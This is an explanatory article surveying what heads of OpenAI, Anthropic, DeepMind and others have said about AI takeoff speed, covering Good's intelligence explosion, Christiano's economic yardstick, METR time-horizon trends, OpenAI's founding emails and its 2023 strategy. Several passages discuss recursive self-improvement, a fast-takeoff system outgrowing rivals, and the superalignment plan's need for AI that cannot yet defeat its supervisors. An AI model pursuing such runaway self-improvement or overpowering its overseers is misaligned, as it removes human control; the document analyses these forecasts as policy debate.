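# What the Leaders of Frontier AI Companies Have Said About Takeoff Speed

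## What does "takeoff speed" mean, and whose statements count?

In writing about artificial intelligence, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. A slow takeoff lasts years, which leaves time to react, while a fast takeoff lasts months or less. Older texts call these "soft" and "hard" takeoffs. The views of the heads and senior researchers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals carry weight because these people see systems that outsiders have not seen and decide how fast to build the next ones. They disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier statements. A fair part of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different things.

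A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, while takeoff concerns what happens afterwards. Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a New York Times conference in December 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people think and matter much less. He was describing a short timeline followed by slow change, which is close to what OpenAI had called the safest of four possible combinations of timeline and takeoff speed in 2023. The statistician I. J. Good held roughly the reverse view in 1965. He thought a machine far smarter than any person would more likely than not exist by the end of the century, up to 35 years away, and he expected an intelligence explosion once it did.

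Each company defines AGI, the starting point of a takeoff, differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". The end point is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Two leaders can agree on every technical fact and still give different takeoff lengths because they measure from different starting points.

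### Good's argument for an explosion

Nearly every claim that a takeoff will be fast descends from a short passage by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
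3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded, in a line that Gizmodo reprints, that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". (Good added a condition: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.)

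The first two steps are hard to deny, but the third shows only that improvement could continue, not how fast. Each round of redesign might take less time than the one before, or more time if the easy improvements are made first. Besides the design work, somebody or something has to make the chips, supply the electricity and wait for the experiments to finish, and none of that is an intellectual activity in Good's sense. So someone can accept the whole argument and still expect takeoff to last ten years.

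Speakers often confuse Good's "intelligence explosion" with recursive self-improvement (RSI) and the singularity. RSI is the process in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in capability, one possible outcome of RSI. The singularity is a looser term for the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict.

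RSI has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, companies use their own AI systems to speed up research, so that each generation contributes to the next. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says leading companies already do this. "Full" RSI is the same loop with no people in it. When OpenAI wrote in 2026 of "early signs" of RSI in its systems, it can only have meant the weak sense. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts that many observers pointed to the large gap between agents that write code at an engineer's request and agents that run the entire effort.

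### Christiano's economic yardstick

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject widely known, measured takeoff speed in calendar time. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, he defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, instead used economic output in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now grows about 3% a year and doubles in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, about six times the current rate, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

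Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought a slightly worse version of AGI, being easier to build, should come first and would already transform the world. People who expect a fast takeoff dispute that this earlier system would be so useful. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet, so a near-AGI might also be of little use until it crosses some threshold. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select their AI for it. His reply weakens the analogy but doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows whether AI research will produce useful systems at every stage on the way to AGI.

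Measuring takeoff by economic output can also mislead. Regulation and slow adoption could hold output near its old trend while AI capability climbs steadily for years. The economy might then skip the four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast only because firms were late to use existing AI.

The terms confuse even specialists. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI changes the world earlier than in a fast one, because weaker systems matter too, yet many readers take "slow takeoff" to mean that AGI is a long way off. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues for saying "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Slow also differs from continuous, because progress can be very steep without any jumps. Altman usually says just "slow". Two outsiders defended the OpenAI position in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, but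 they had to guess that he also meant "continuous".

### Three things that leaders call "speed"

A company head who says that things will move fast may be talking about AI capability, scientific progress or the economy. Rapid progress in one need not bring equally rapid progress in the others. Capability can rise as soon as a company finishes training a new model. Science also needs experiments, which take time because cells must divide and drug trials must follow patients long enough for the disease to show itself. Economic change depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, which must buy it, trust it and reorganise around it, often with a regulator's permission. At each stage, the parts that AI has not sped up come to limit the overall speed, as Amdahl's law describes.

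So a leader can call one of these fast and another slow without contradiction. Suppose someone predicts that AI will outdo Nobel laureates within two years, that it will take a decade to defeat most diseases, and that the economy will grow by 10% a year. These forecasts are compatible. An AI may be capable of doing a fifth of the world's office work, but this changes the economy only once employers hand the work over. Leaders contradict themselves only if they make incompatible statements about the same quantity. The loose terminology is convenient for them, though, because a forecast that proves wrong about the economy can still be defended as a forecast about capability.

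### Speed and acceleration

Another ambiguity affects every "exponential" in the leaders' statements. The usual measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, record how long they take, and give the same tasks to an AI. They then fit a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human completion time, and use it to estimate the task length at which the AI would succeed half the time. This length is the AI's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI runs.

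If an AI's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/7, or about 3.3, in a year. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/4, or 8. The second rate is much faster, but both are steady exponential growth, with a constant percentage gain each month. Growth accelerates, in the sense used here, only if the doubling time shrinks. In the last row below, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

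| Pattern of growth | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 20 hours |
| Doubles every 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 181 hours |
| Starts at 7 months, each doubling 20% shorter | 3.7 hours | about 37 hours | over 400 hours |

For the first year the accelerating series is hard to tell from the slowest one, and after two years it is still behind the four-month series. But infinitely many of its doublings would take only 7 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 35 months in total, so mathematically the horizon becomes infinite before the end of the third year. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the popular term comes from this usage. A real process would hit some limit first. An intelligence explosion means growth that follows this accelerating pattern, so a leader who cites steady exponential growth has not yet given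 evidence for one.

The doubling time of METR's time horizon has probably shrunk. METR's original estimate was about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and an exponential curve fitted those data much better than one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and interpreted this as somewhat faster progress without a very large jump. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) got 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The old tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so the choice of tasks changes the estimate by about a fifth, but both sets give a shorter doubling time for the later period. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about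 how long the tasks take humans changes the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Direct evidence of acceleration came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the change. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but it is a single increase in pace, and an explosion would require the pace to keep increasing.

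AI capability advances at different speeds on different kinds of work, and all these figures lean towards work that a computer can check. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. The gap is also wide in ordinary company work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's tasks, and 41 times longer than Google's.

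### The speakers, and how they speak

The table lists the people whose statements come up most often.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI |
| Jakub Pachocki | Became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan | Co-founders of Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind; since August 2026 chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet |
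| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Senior vice president; has run Google DeepMind since August 2026 |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind |
| Elon Musk | Co-founder of OpenAI, whose board he left in 2018; founder of xAI, now SpaceXAI |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive of Meta |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind; joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI division |
| Yann LeCun | Long Meta's chief AI scientist; left to found a company of his own |
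| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist; co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 |
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek |

The Google entries are new. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on 5 August 2026 a change that took Hassabis out of day-to-day management. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found a company that aims to automate research. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reports Dean's remark that outside a public company a team can make decisions that do not purely serve the company's financial interests. A person who changes jobs may also speak more or less freely.

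The form of a statement matters as much as the speaker. An essay is the best guide to a leader's considered reasoning, because the author had time to choose the words and attach conditions, but it is also written to persuade. Leaders are less scripted in interviews, but they also give loose one-line answers, often to questions that confuse timelines with takeoff.

Private emails are imperfect evidence of belief. They weren't written for the public, but their writers still wanted something, usually money, a recruit or control of a company. Most of the known ones surfaced through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the two sides picked them to help win the case. Messages to staff fall between private emails and public statements. In an August 2026 note to employees, Hassabis said that AGI was close at hand and explained a change of leadership at a lab that had just lost several senior people.

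A joint paper tends to include only claims that its most reluctant signatory will accept, so a strong claim is much better evidence of any one author's views than a mild claim. A company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks lawsuits and penalties, which makes its figures about the past fairly trustworthy. The same risk leads lawyers to list every danger they can think of, so a warning that AI might soon improve itself is poor evidence that the chief executive expects it.

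The companies' own research reports are the hardest statements to judge. When Anthropic published figures on AI-written code in 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw in them "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", and outside readers cannot separate the two. Independent checks help only partly. METR had unusual access for its assessment of Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster.

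## What did the founders of AI labs expect before 2020?

Shane Legg wrote about superintelligence before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mostly a mathematical study of how an ideal agent would behave in an environment it knows nothing about in advance. In the closing chapter, he warns that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

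In 2011, an interviewer for the forum LessWrong asked Legg how likely a human-level AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no figure, but he thought the people who had built the machine would probably scale it up to a superhuman level before it started improving itself. From then on, progress might be very fast, or some limit might make it impossible, and he didn't think anyone knew which.

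Legg gave more definite timelines. On December 31, 2011, he repeated an older forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI", with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, within eight years. The gap of about six years between a crude general system and a human-level one is closer to the gradual progress Christiano described than to a sudden arrival. Neither forecast covers what happens after AI reaches human level.

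### Altman's posts of 2015

Sam Altman wrote two blog posts about machine intelligence in early 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had not yet founded OpenAI. In the first, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people would barely notice. Because of recursive self-improvement, he found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether such AI was ten years away or a hundred. He also made the comparison with chimpanzees that Christiano tried to answer three years later.

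Altman's mathematical argument for a vertical rise was mistaken. He called AI progress a "double exponential" because several of its ingredients grow exponentially at once, but multiplying exponentials together gives an ordinary exponential. If computing power and the quality of programs each double every two years, their product doubles every year. A true double exponential needs a shrinking doubling time, which only feedback from better AI could produce here. Altman's case for a sudden takeoff therefore depended on recursive self-improvement, as Good's had, and hardware growth contributed only a higher starting speed.

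Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, came out in the week of 6 March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In it, he asked governments to regulate the field. He suggested that, past a certain point, the rules could require a person to intervene before each new iteration of self-improving software. He was not optimistic that such rules would stop anything except honest accidents. He also wanted the first superhuman system to detect rival projects but take no action against them. Special rules for the first system make sense only if it might gain a long lead over the second.

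Altman thanked "especially Dario" for reading the drafts. Dario Amodei, who moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016, focused his own research on less speculative problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he co-wrote, set aside extreme scenarios on the grounds that accidents in ordinary machine learning systems could be discussed more precisely. In 2017 he, Christiano, Legg and others published a method for training an AI on people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Practising on weak systems is good preparation only if the dangerous ones resemble them, which is more likely in a gradual takeoff. But the work would have been worth doing for other reasons, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei expected.

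### A counterweight to DeepMind

On 25 May 2015, in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, Altman told Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not", he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the aim as AI for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

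Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014. In a comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge, he wrote that progress was close to exponential and that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. In July 2017 he told American state governors that by the time regulators reacted to AI it would be too late. The Edge comment is about timelines, but the advice to the governors assumes a fast takeoff, since in a slow one regulators would have time to react. (Mark Zuckerberg thought this was fearmongering. In remarks that a New York Times reporter passed on to Musk's office in 2016, he said machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up".)

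Musk privately worried about who would win the race to build advanced AI. In February 2016, he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and said it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that it probably had a more than 10% chance of building a true "deep mind" within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research head, was more cautious about timing. He replied that the field still lacked key ideas and was "doing pretty badly with language right now".

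### Sutskever's email on hard takeoff

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research. An interviewer asked what would stop a villain from using it. Altman answered that "many, many AIs" would hold off the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than everything else. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes his answer and objects that both sides were discussing who would "use" such an intelligence "as if it were a microwave".

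Altman's defence works only if takeoff is slow. When AI improves gradually, many systems of similar strength exist at any time, and the others can restrain a dangerous one. In a fast takeoff, the first system past some threshold outgrows the others before they can respond, however many there are.

On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the released copy sent Musk a link to the essay. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour with a summary of the worry. A lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI, which will then take off if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. He concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit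 from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever said that OpenAI's policy on openness had to allow for a hard takeoff, not that he expected one. He gave recruitment as a reason to be open in the meantime. Part of this reached the public. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply for a Wired fact-checker conceding that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". The draft did not mention recruitment or hard takeoff.

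### "Waking up to AGI"

In an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, Sutskever predicted that hardware for deep learning would become ten times faster every year for four to five years. That would make it 10,000 times faster after four years, compared with four times faster under the usual version of Moore's law, in which speed doubles every two years. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which puts AGI in 2023 to 2025 at the earliest.

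Later writers call the situation Sutskever described a compute overhang, in which a new method could immediately use computing power that already exists, causing a sudden jump in capability. A month earlier, he had described how a system might keep improving through "self-play", in which AI agents compete against one another. Because each agent always faces an opponent at its own level, he said, it can win only by getting smarter, "without bound".

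But Sutskever was also asking Musk, an important donor, to help fund OpenAI's expansion from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and the prospect of AGI within a decade strengthened his case. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", if possible through exclusive access to a start-up's chips. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's draft of the launch announcement, which said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few".

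### Who would control it

By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money, but they fell out over who should run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive with a majority of the shares. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that since they all feared Hassabis might create one, it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

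Control of a company amounts to dictatorship only if the company's AI gives it a lead that nobody else can close. A fast takeoff is the simplest way to get such a lead, but a firm with most of the world's best chips could also stay ahead through a slow one, so the letter does not prove that Brockman and Sutskever expected a fast takeoff. Notes by Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, suggest that they didn't think AGI was imminent. She wrote that they might accept Musk's near-full control at first if an ironclad agreement spread power more widely after two or three years. They would hardly have considered this if they had expected AGI within that period.

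Musk rejected the letter within ten minutes and left the board in February 2018. He had come to think that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" unless it joined his car company, Tesla.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In January 2018, Brockman replied to that warning that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He proposed a "better red than dead" outlook, a reference to the Cold War slogan meaning that surrender is better than nuclear war. Under this outlook, OpenAI would try to build safe AGI but would not risk the world in a race that stayed close until the end.

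The OpenAI Charter turned this attitude into a commitment three months later. It expresses concern that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years", with details to be worked out case by case.

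The clause depends on someone seeing AGI coming two years ahead at a rival company that keeps its best work secret. That could happen in a gradual takeoff, but if a lab could wake up to AGI one morning, as Sutskever had imagined, the clause might never apply. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival counts as value-aligned, and its founders had spent years describing the most likely rival as a possible dictatorship. Still, few companies have ever promised to abandon their main business in favour of a competitor, and it is hard to see why one would unless its founders took the danger of a late race seriously. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned rival even if investors got nothing, and it named AGI's "potential to cause rapid change" as a safety concern.

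Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Google would not be the only company to build AGI. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that this intensified a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. The founders would reply that Google was going to build AGI anyway, as Altman assumed in his first email to Musk. Neither claim can be tested, but OpenAI's founding did help to start a race, and by 2018 OpenAI was promising to guard against such a race.

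### Private and public versions

The founders described a similarly large danger in private and in public, and Altman's 2015 posts are if anything blunter than his emails. Their private and public accounts differ more on how AGI would arrive. Five months after Sutskever imagined waking up to it, Altman wrote publicly in *The Merge* (2017) that humans and machines were joining in "a gradual process" that had begun a few years earlier, with phones and social media feeds that people already obeyed. But he ended by warning that double exponentials "get away from you fast", and he described AI helping to design better chips for more AI.

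The contrast is between two different people, so it doesn't show that OpenAI believed one thing and published another. Altman was also discussing a different question. Hudson (2017) objected in *We're not in The Merge* that the singularity concerns how fast machines improve, while Altman's merge was about human intelligence speeding up, and that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring people along. Altman's merge includes checking one's phone, so it would look gradual even if superintelligence arrived suddenly.

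### What the lawsuit brought out

After Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, the company quoted emails selectively in its replies. In the main text of its first response, a post that March, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email on openness but left out the sentence about hard takeoff and the remark about recruitment. Readers of that passage would not learn that the argument had been about takeoff. In a second release that December, OpenAI (2024) quoted Musk as saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but included the rest of his sentence, "but this will change quickly", only in the full email further down.

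OpenAI's copies also differ from the court's. One phrase in the September 2017 letter is worded differently, and OpenAI's version of Brockman's January 2018 email lacks a gibe that Hassabis had set up an industry body to draw attention away from OpenAI. Other passages are blacked out in both. Some of the most important discussions may never have reached email. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in writing. Nearly everything in the collection about DeepMind comes from its competitors.

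The trial in the spring of 2026 did little to fill these gaps. The early exhibits, as The Verge summarised them, were mainly about money and control, and showed that Musk had largely drafted OpenAI's mission and that Brockman and Sutskever had worried about his power over the company. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits, so no court has decided what the founders intended. The fear that led to OpenAI's founding persisted after it stopped being a pure research lab. In a February 2023 text message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Altman told Musk he thought OpenAI had ensured that neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control".

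## Why did OpenAI call short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination?

In February 2023, Altman set out OpenAI's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote in a footnote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. Of these four combinations, he wrote, "many of us" thought the safest was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Altman explained only why they favored that combination, but his reasoning also has implications for the other three.

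| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | OpenAI's choice: an early start, then years to learn from each system | Little time before AGI and little after it |
| **Long timelines** | The most time of all, but unlikely, because spare computing power builds up | Decades to prepare, then a sudden jump |

The case for short timelines depends on the claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Otherwise, longer timelines would seem safer, since they would leave more years to prepare. The two outsiders who defended OpenAI's position on LessWrong conceded that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be even better, if anyone could choose them.

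### Why an early start might slow the takeoff

Altman's main reason was the compute overhang, which was also the basis for Sutskever's remark about waking up to AGI. Suppose a lab discovers how to build AGI and can afford to run 1,000 copies. If the discovery comes ten years later and computing costs halve every two years, the same money pays for 32,000 copies, and the lab can put them all to work on AI research almost at once. If the discovery comes early, the lab has to wait for more chips before it can run that many, and chip factories take years to build.

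The argument tacitly assumes that the builders of an early AGI would already be using nearly all the computing power they could get. A lab that built AGI for $100 million, when investors would gladly pay $100 billion for a bigger one, would have a short timeline but a large overhang of spare computing power. The overhang depends on how far AI software lags behind the available hardware. If research stopped for ten years while chip factories kept running, the gap would widen, but if both stopped, it would stay the same. The argument is therefore strongest against a pause in research alone, and it gives no general reason to hurry.

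Altman also wrote that short timelines seem "more amenable to coordination", without saying why. His defenders on LessWrong suggested some reasons. In 2023 only a handful of labs were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most at least said they took the risks seriously. Training a leading model also took so much hardware that it would have been hard to do in secret. Over time, costs would fall and more labs would join, including Chinese ones.

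Even if all this is right, OpenAI's plan gives up time before AGI to gain time during the takeoff. The later time may well be worth more, because researchers can then experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and because governments tend to write rules only after they have seen a problem. For example, Scott Alexander wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that safety researchers in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful from industrial robot arms.

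But the argument depends on how many years are lost before takeoff for each year added to it. Alexander reported that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 in about a year, which he thought was something of an overreaction. Suppose that companies' haste did bring superintelligence 12 years closer, and that it also made the takeoff last three years instead of one. For the trade to be worthwhile, each year gained would have to be worth at least six of the years lost. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and OpenAI published none.

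### Iterative deployment

OpenAI therefore adopted a policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing each system as it is built, watching how people use and misuse it, and applying the lessons to the next one. It wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would let people and institutions understand what was happening and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low.

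Altman thought that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that even a transition that started slowly would probably go fast in its final stages. So he wrote that the leading labs might need to slow down together at critical points, and that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models. OpenAI also promised to become more cautious as AGI approached and to change its release policy if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits.

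Alexander compared this to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and keeps drilling until then. He also pointed out that the argument for gradual change doesn't support what OpenAI was doing. A lab that wanted society to adapt would release a system, then wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

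Alexander himself offered a reply. Suppose the more careful labs are two years ahead of the less careful ones. They can use up that lead only once, by slowing down until the others catch up. Slowing down early would give their researchers two more years with weak chatbots, while waiting would give them two more years with systems that could design weapons. So they should hurry now and slow down later. But this works only if the lead lasts. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator.

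### Rivals, chips and the urge to ship

If building early mainly speeds up competitors, it undermines the coordination that Altman hoped for. After ChatGPT, every large technology company saw that there was money in language models, and each new entrant made a joint slowdown harder to arrange. OpenAI's defenders can answer that somebody else would have started the race a little later, with cheaper chips. That is plausible, but it would mean that OpenAI's haste reduced the overhang only slightly. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said it had held the model back partly to avoid accelerating the race, which is some evidence that it took the problem seriously.

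Altman's plans for chips are harder to defend. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more of them. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier. If a shortage of computing power keeps the takeoff slow, someone who wants a slow takeoff should not try to end the shortage.

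One possible reply is that chips in constant use are not an overhang, because capability rises a little each time a new batch goes straight into training and running AI. Altman made a remark consistent with this in September 2025, at the data centre OpenAI and its partners were building in Abilene, Texas. According to Fortune (2025), he said that all the planned sites together would not be enough to meet demand for ChatGPT. But a company that discovered a much better method could switch its data centres from serving customers to the new system within days, unless the method needed a different kind of chip. The reply therefore holds only if methods improve in small, steady steps, and the original worry was about a sudden breakthrough.

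Preferring one of the four combinations also doesn't make it happen. Takeoff speed may depend mostly on facts about the technology that no company controls. If AI can improve itself quickly once it reaches some threshold, starting earlier only means reaching that threshold sooner. Hurrying helps only if hardware determines how fast AI improves and researchers can solve safety problems by trial and error.

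The strategy also matched what an ambitious company would have done anyway. Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI was "a normal corporation", publishing nice statements to deflect criticism. A convenient argument can still be sound, but OpenAI seems to have followed the parts that suited it. It released products often, as the argument recommended, but then set about expanding the supply of chips, which the argument counted against. In 2023 Altman had cited the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control as reasons to trust the company's incentives. In October 2025 OpenAI added a note to the post saying that its information about the company's structure was out of date.

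### From AGI to superintelligence

Three months after the February post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote about what would follow AGI in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The word "superintelligence" had never appeared on the company's official blog before that year, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023). The three founders called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested that the leading projects might agree to limit the growth of AI capability "to a certain rate per year".

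This would directly slow takeoff, whereas the earlier plan had only tried to make a slow takeoff more likely. But the overhang argument applies here too. If labs held their models back while chip factories kept producing, unused computing power would accumulate, and the first lab to break the agreement could leap ahead. A limit on capability would therefore need a limit on chips to be safe. The founders proposed tracking computing power, but not restricting its supply. They rejected stopping altogether as "unintuitively risky" because the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year, more groups were trying to build it, and enforcing a ban might require something like global surveillance.

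In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve, within four years, the problem of controlling superintelligence. Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive before 2030. They explained in a footnote that they were preparing for superintelligence and not just AGI because they were very uncertain how fast the technology would develop. They planned to build an AI about as good as a human safety researcher, run it on vast computing power, and have it work out how to control its successors.

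The plan requires a slow takeoff, or at least a pause in a fast one. AI must be good enough to do the research but not yet able to defeat the people supervising it, and this period must last until the research is finished. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. It never delivered, according to Fortune (2024), whose sources said the team's requests became even harder to meet after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This matters for the whole strategy because extra time during a takeoff does little for safety if a company uses it for something else.

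### Altman's essays of 2024 and 2025

Altman returned to the subject in three essays on his blog. In *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which is about five and a half to eight years if it means two to three thousand days. He also wanted computing power to become cheap and abundant, but by then he presented this as a way to share the benefits of AI and no longer mentioned his worry about the overhang.

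In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence. Altman, in *Reflections*, still held that the best way to make AI safe was to release it gradually. A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) gave something closer to a theory of takeoff:

- A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
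- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
- The economic and social value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially".

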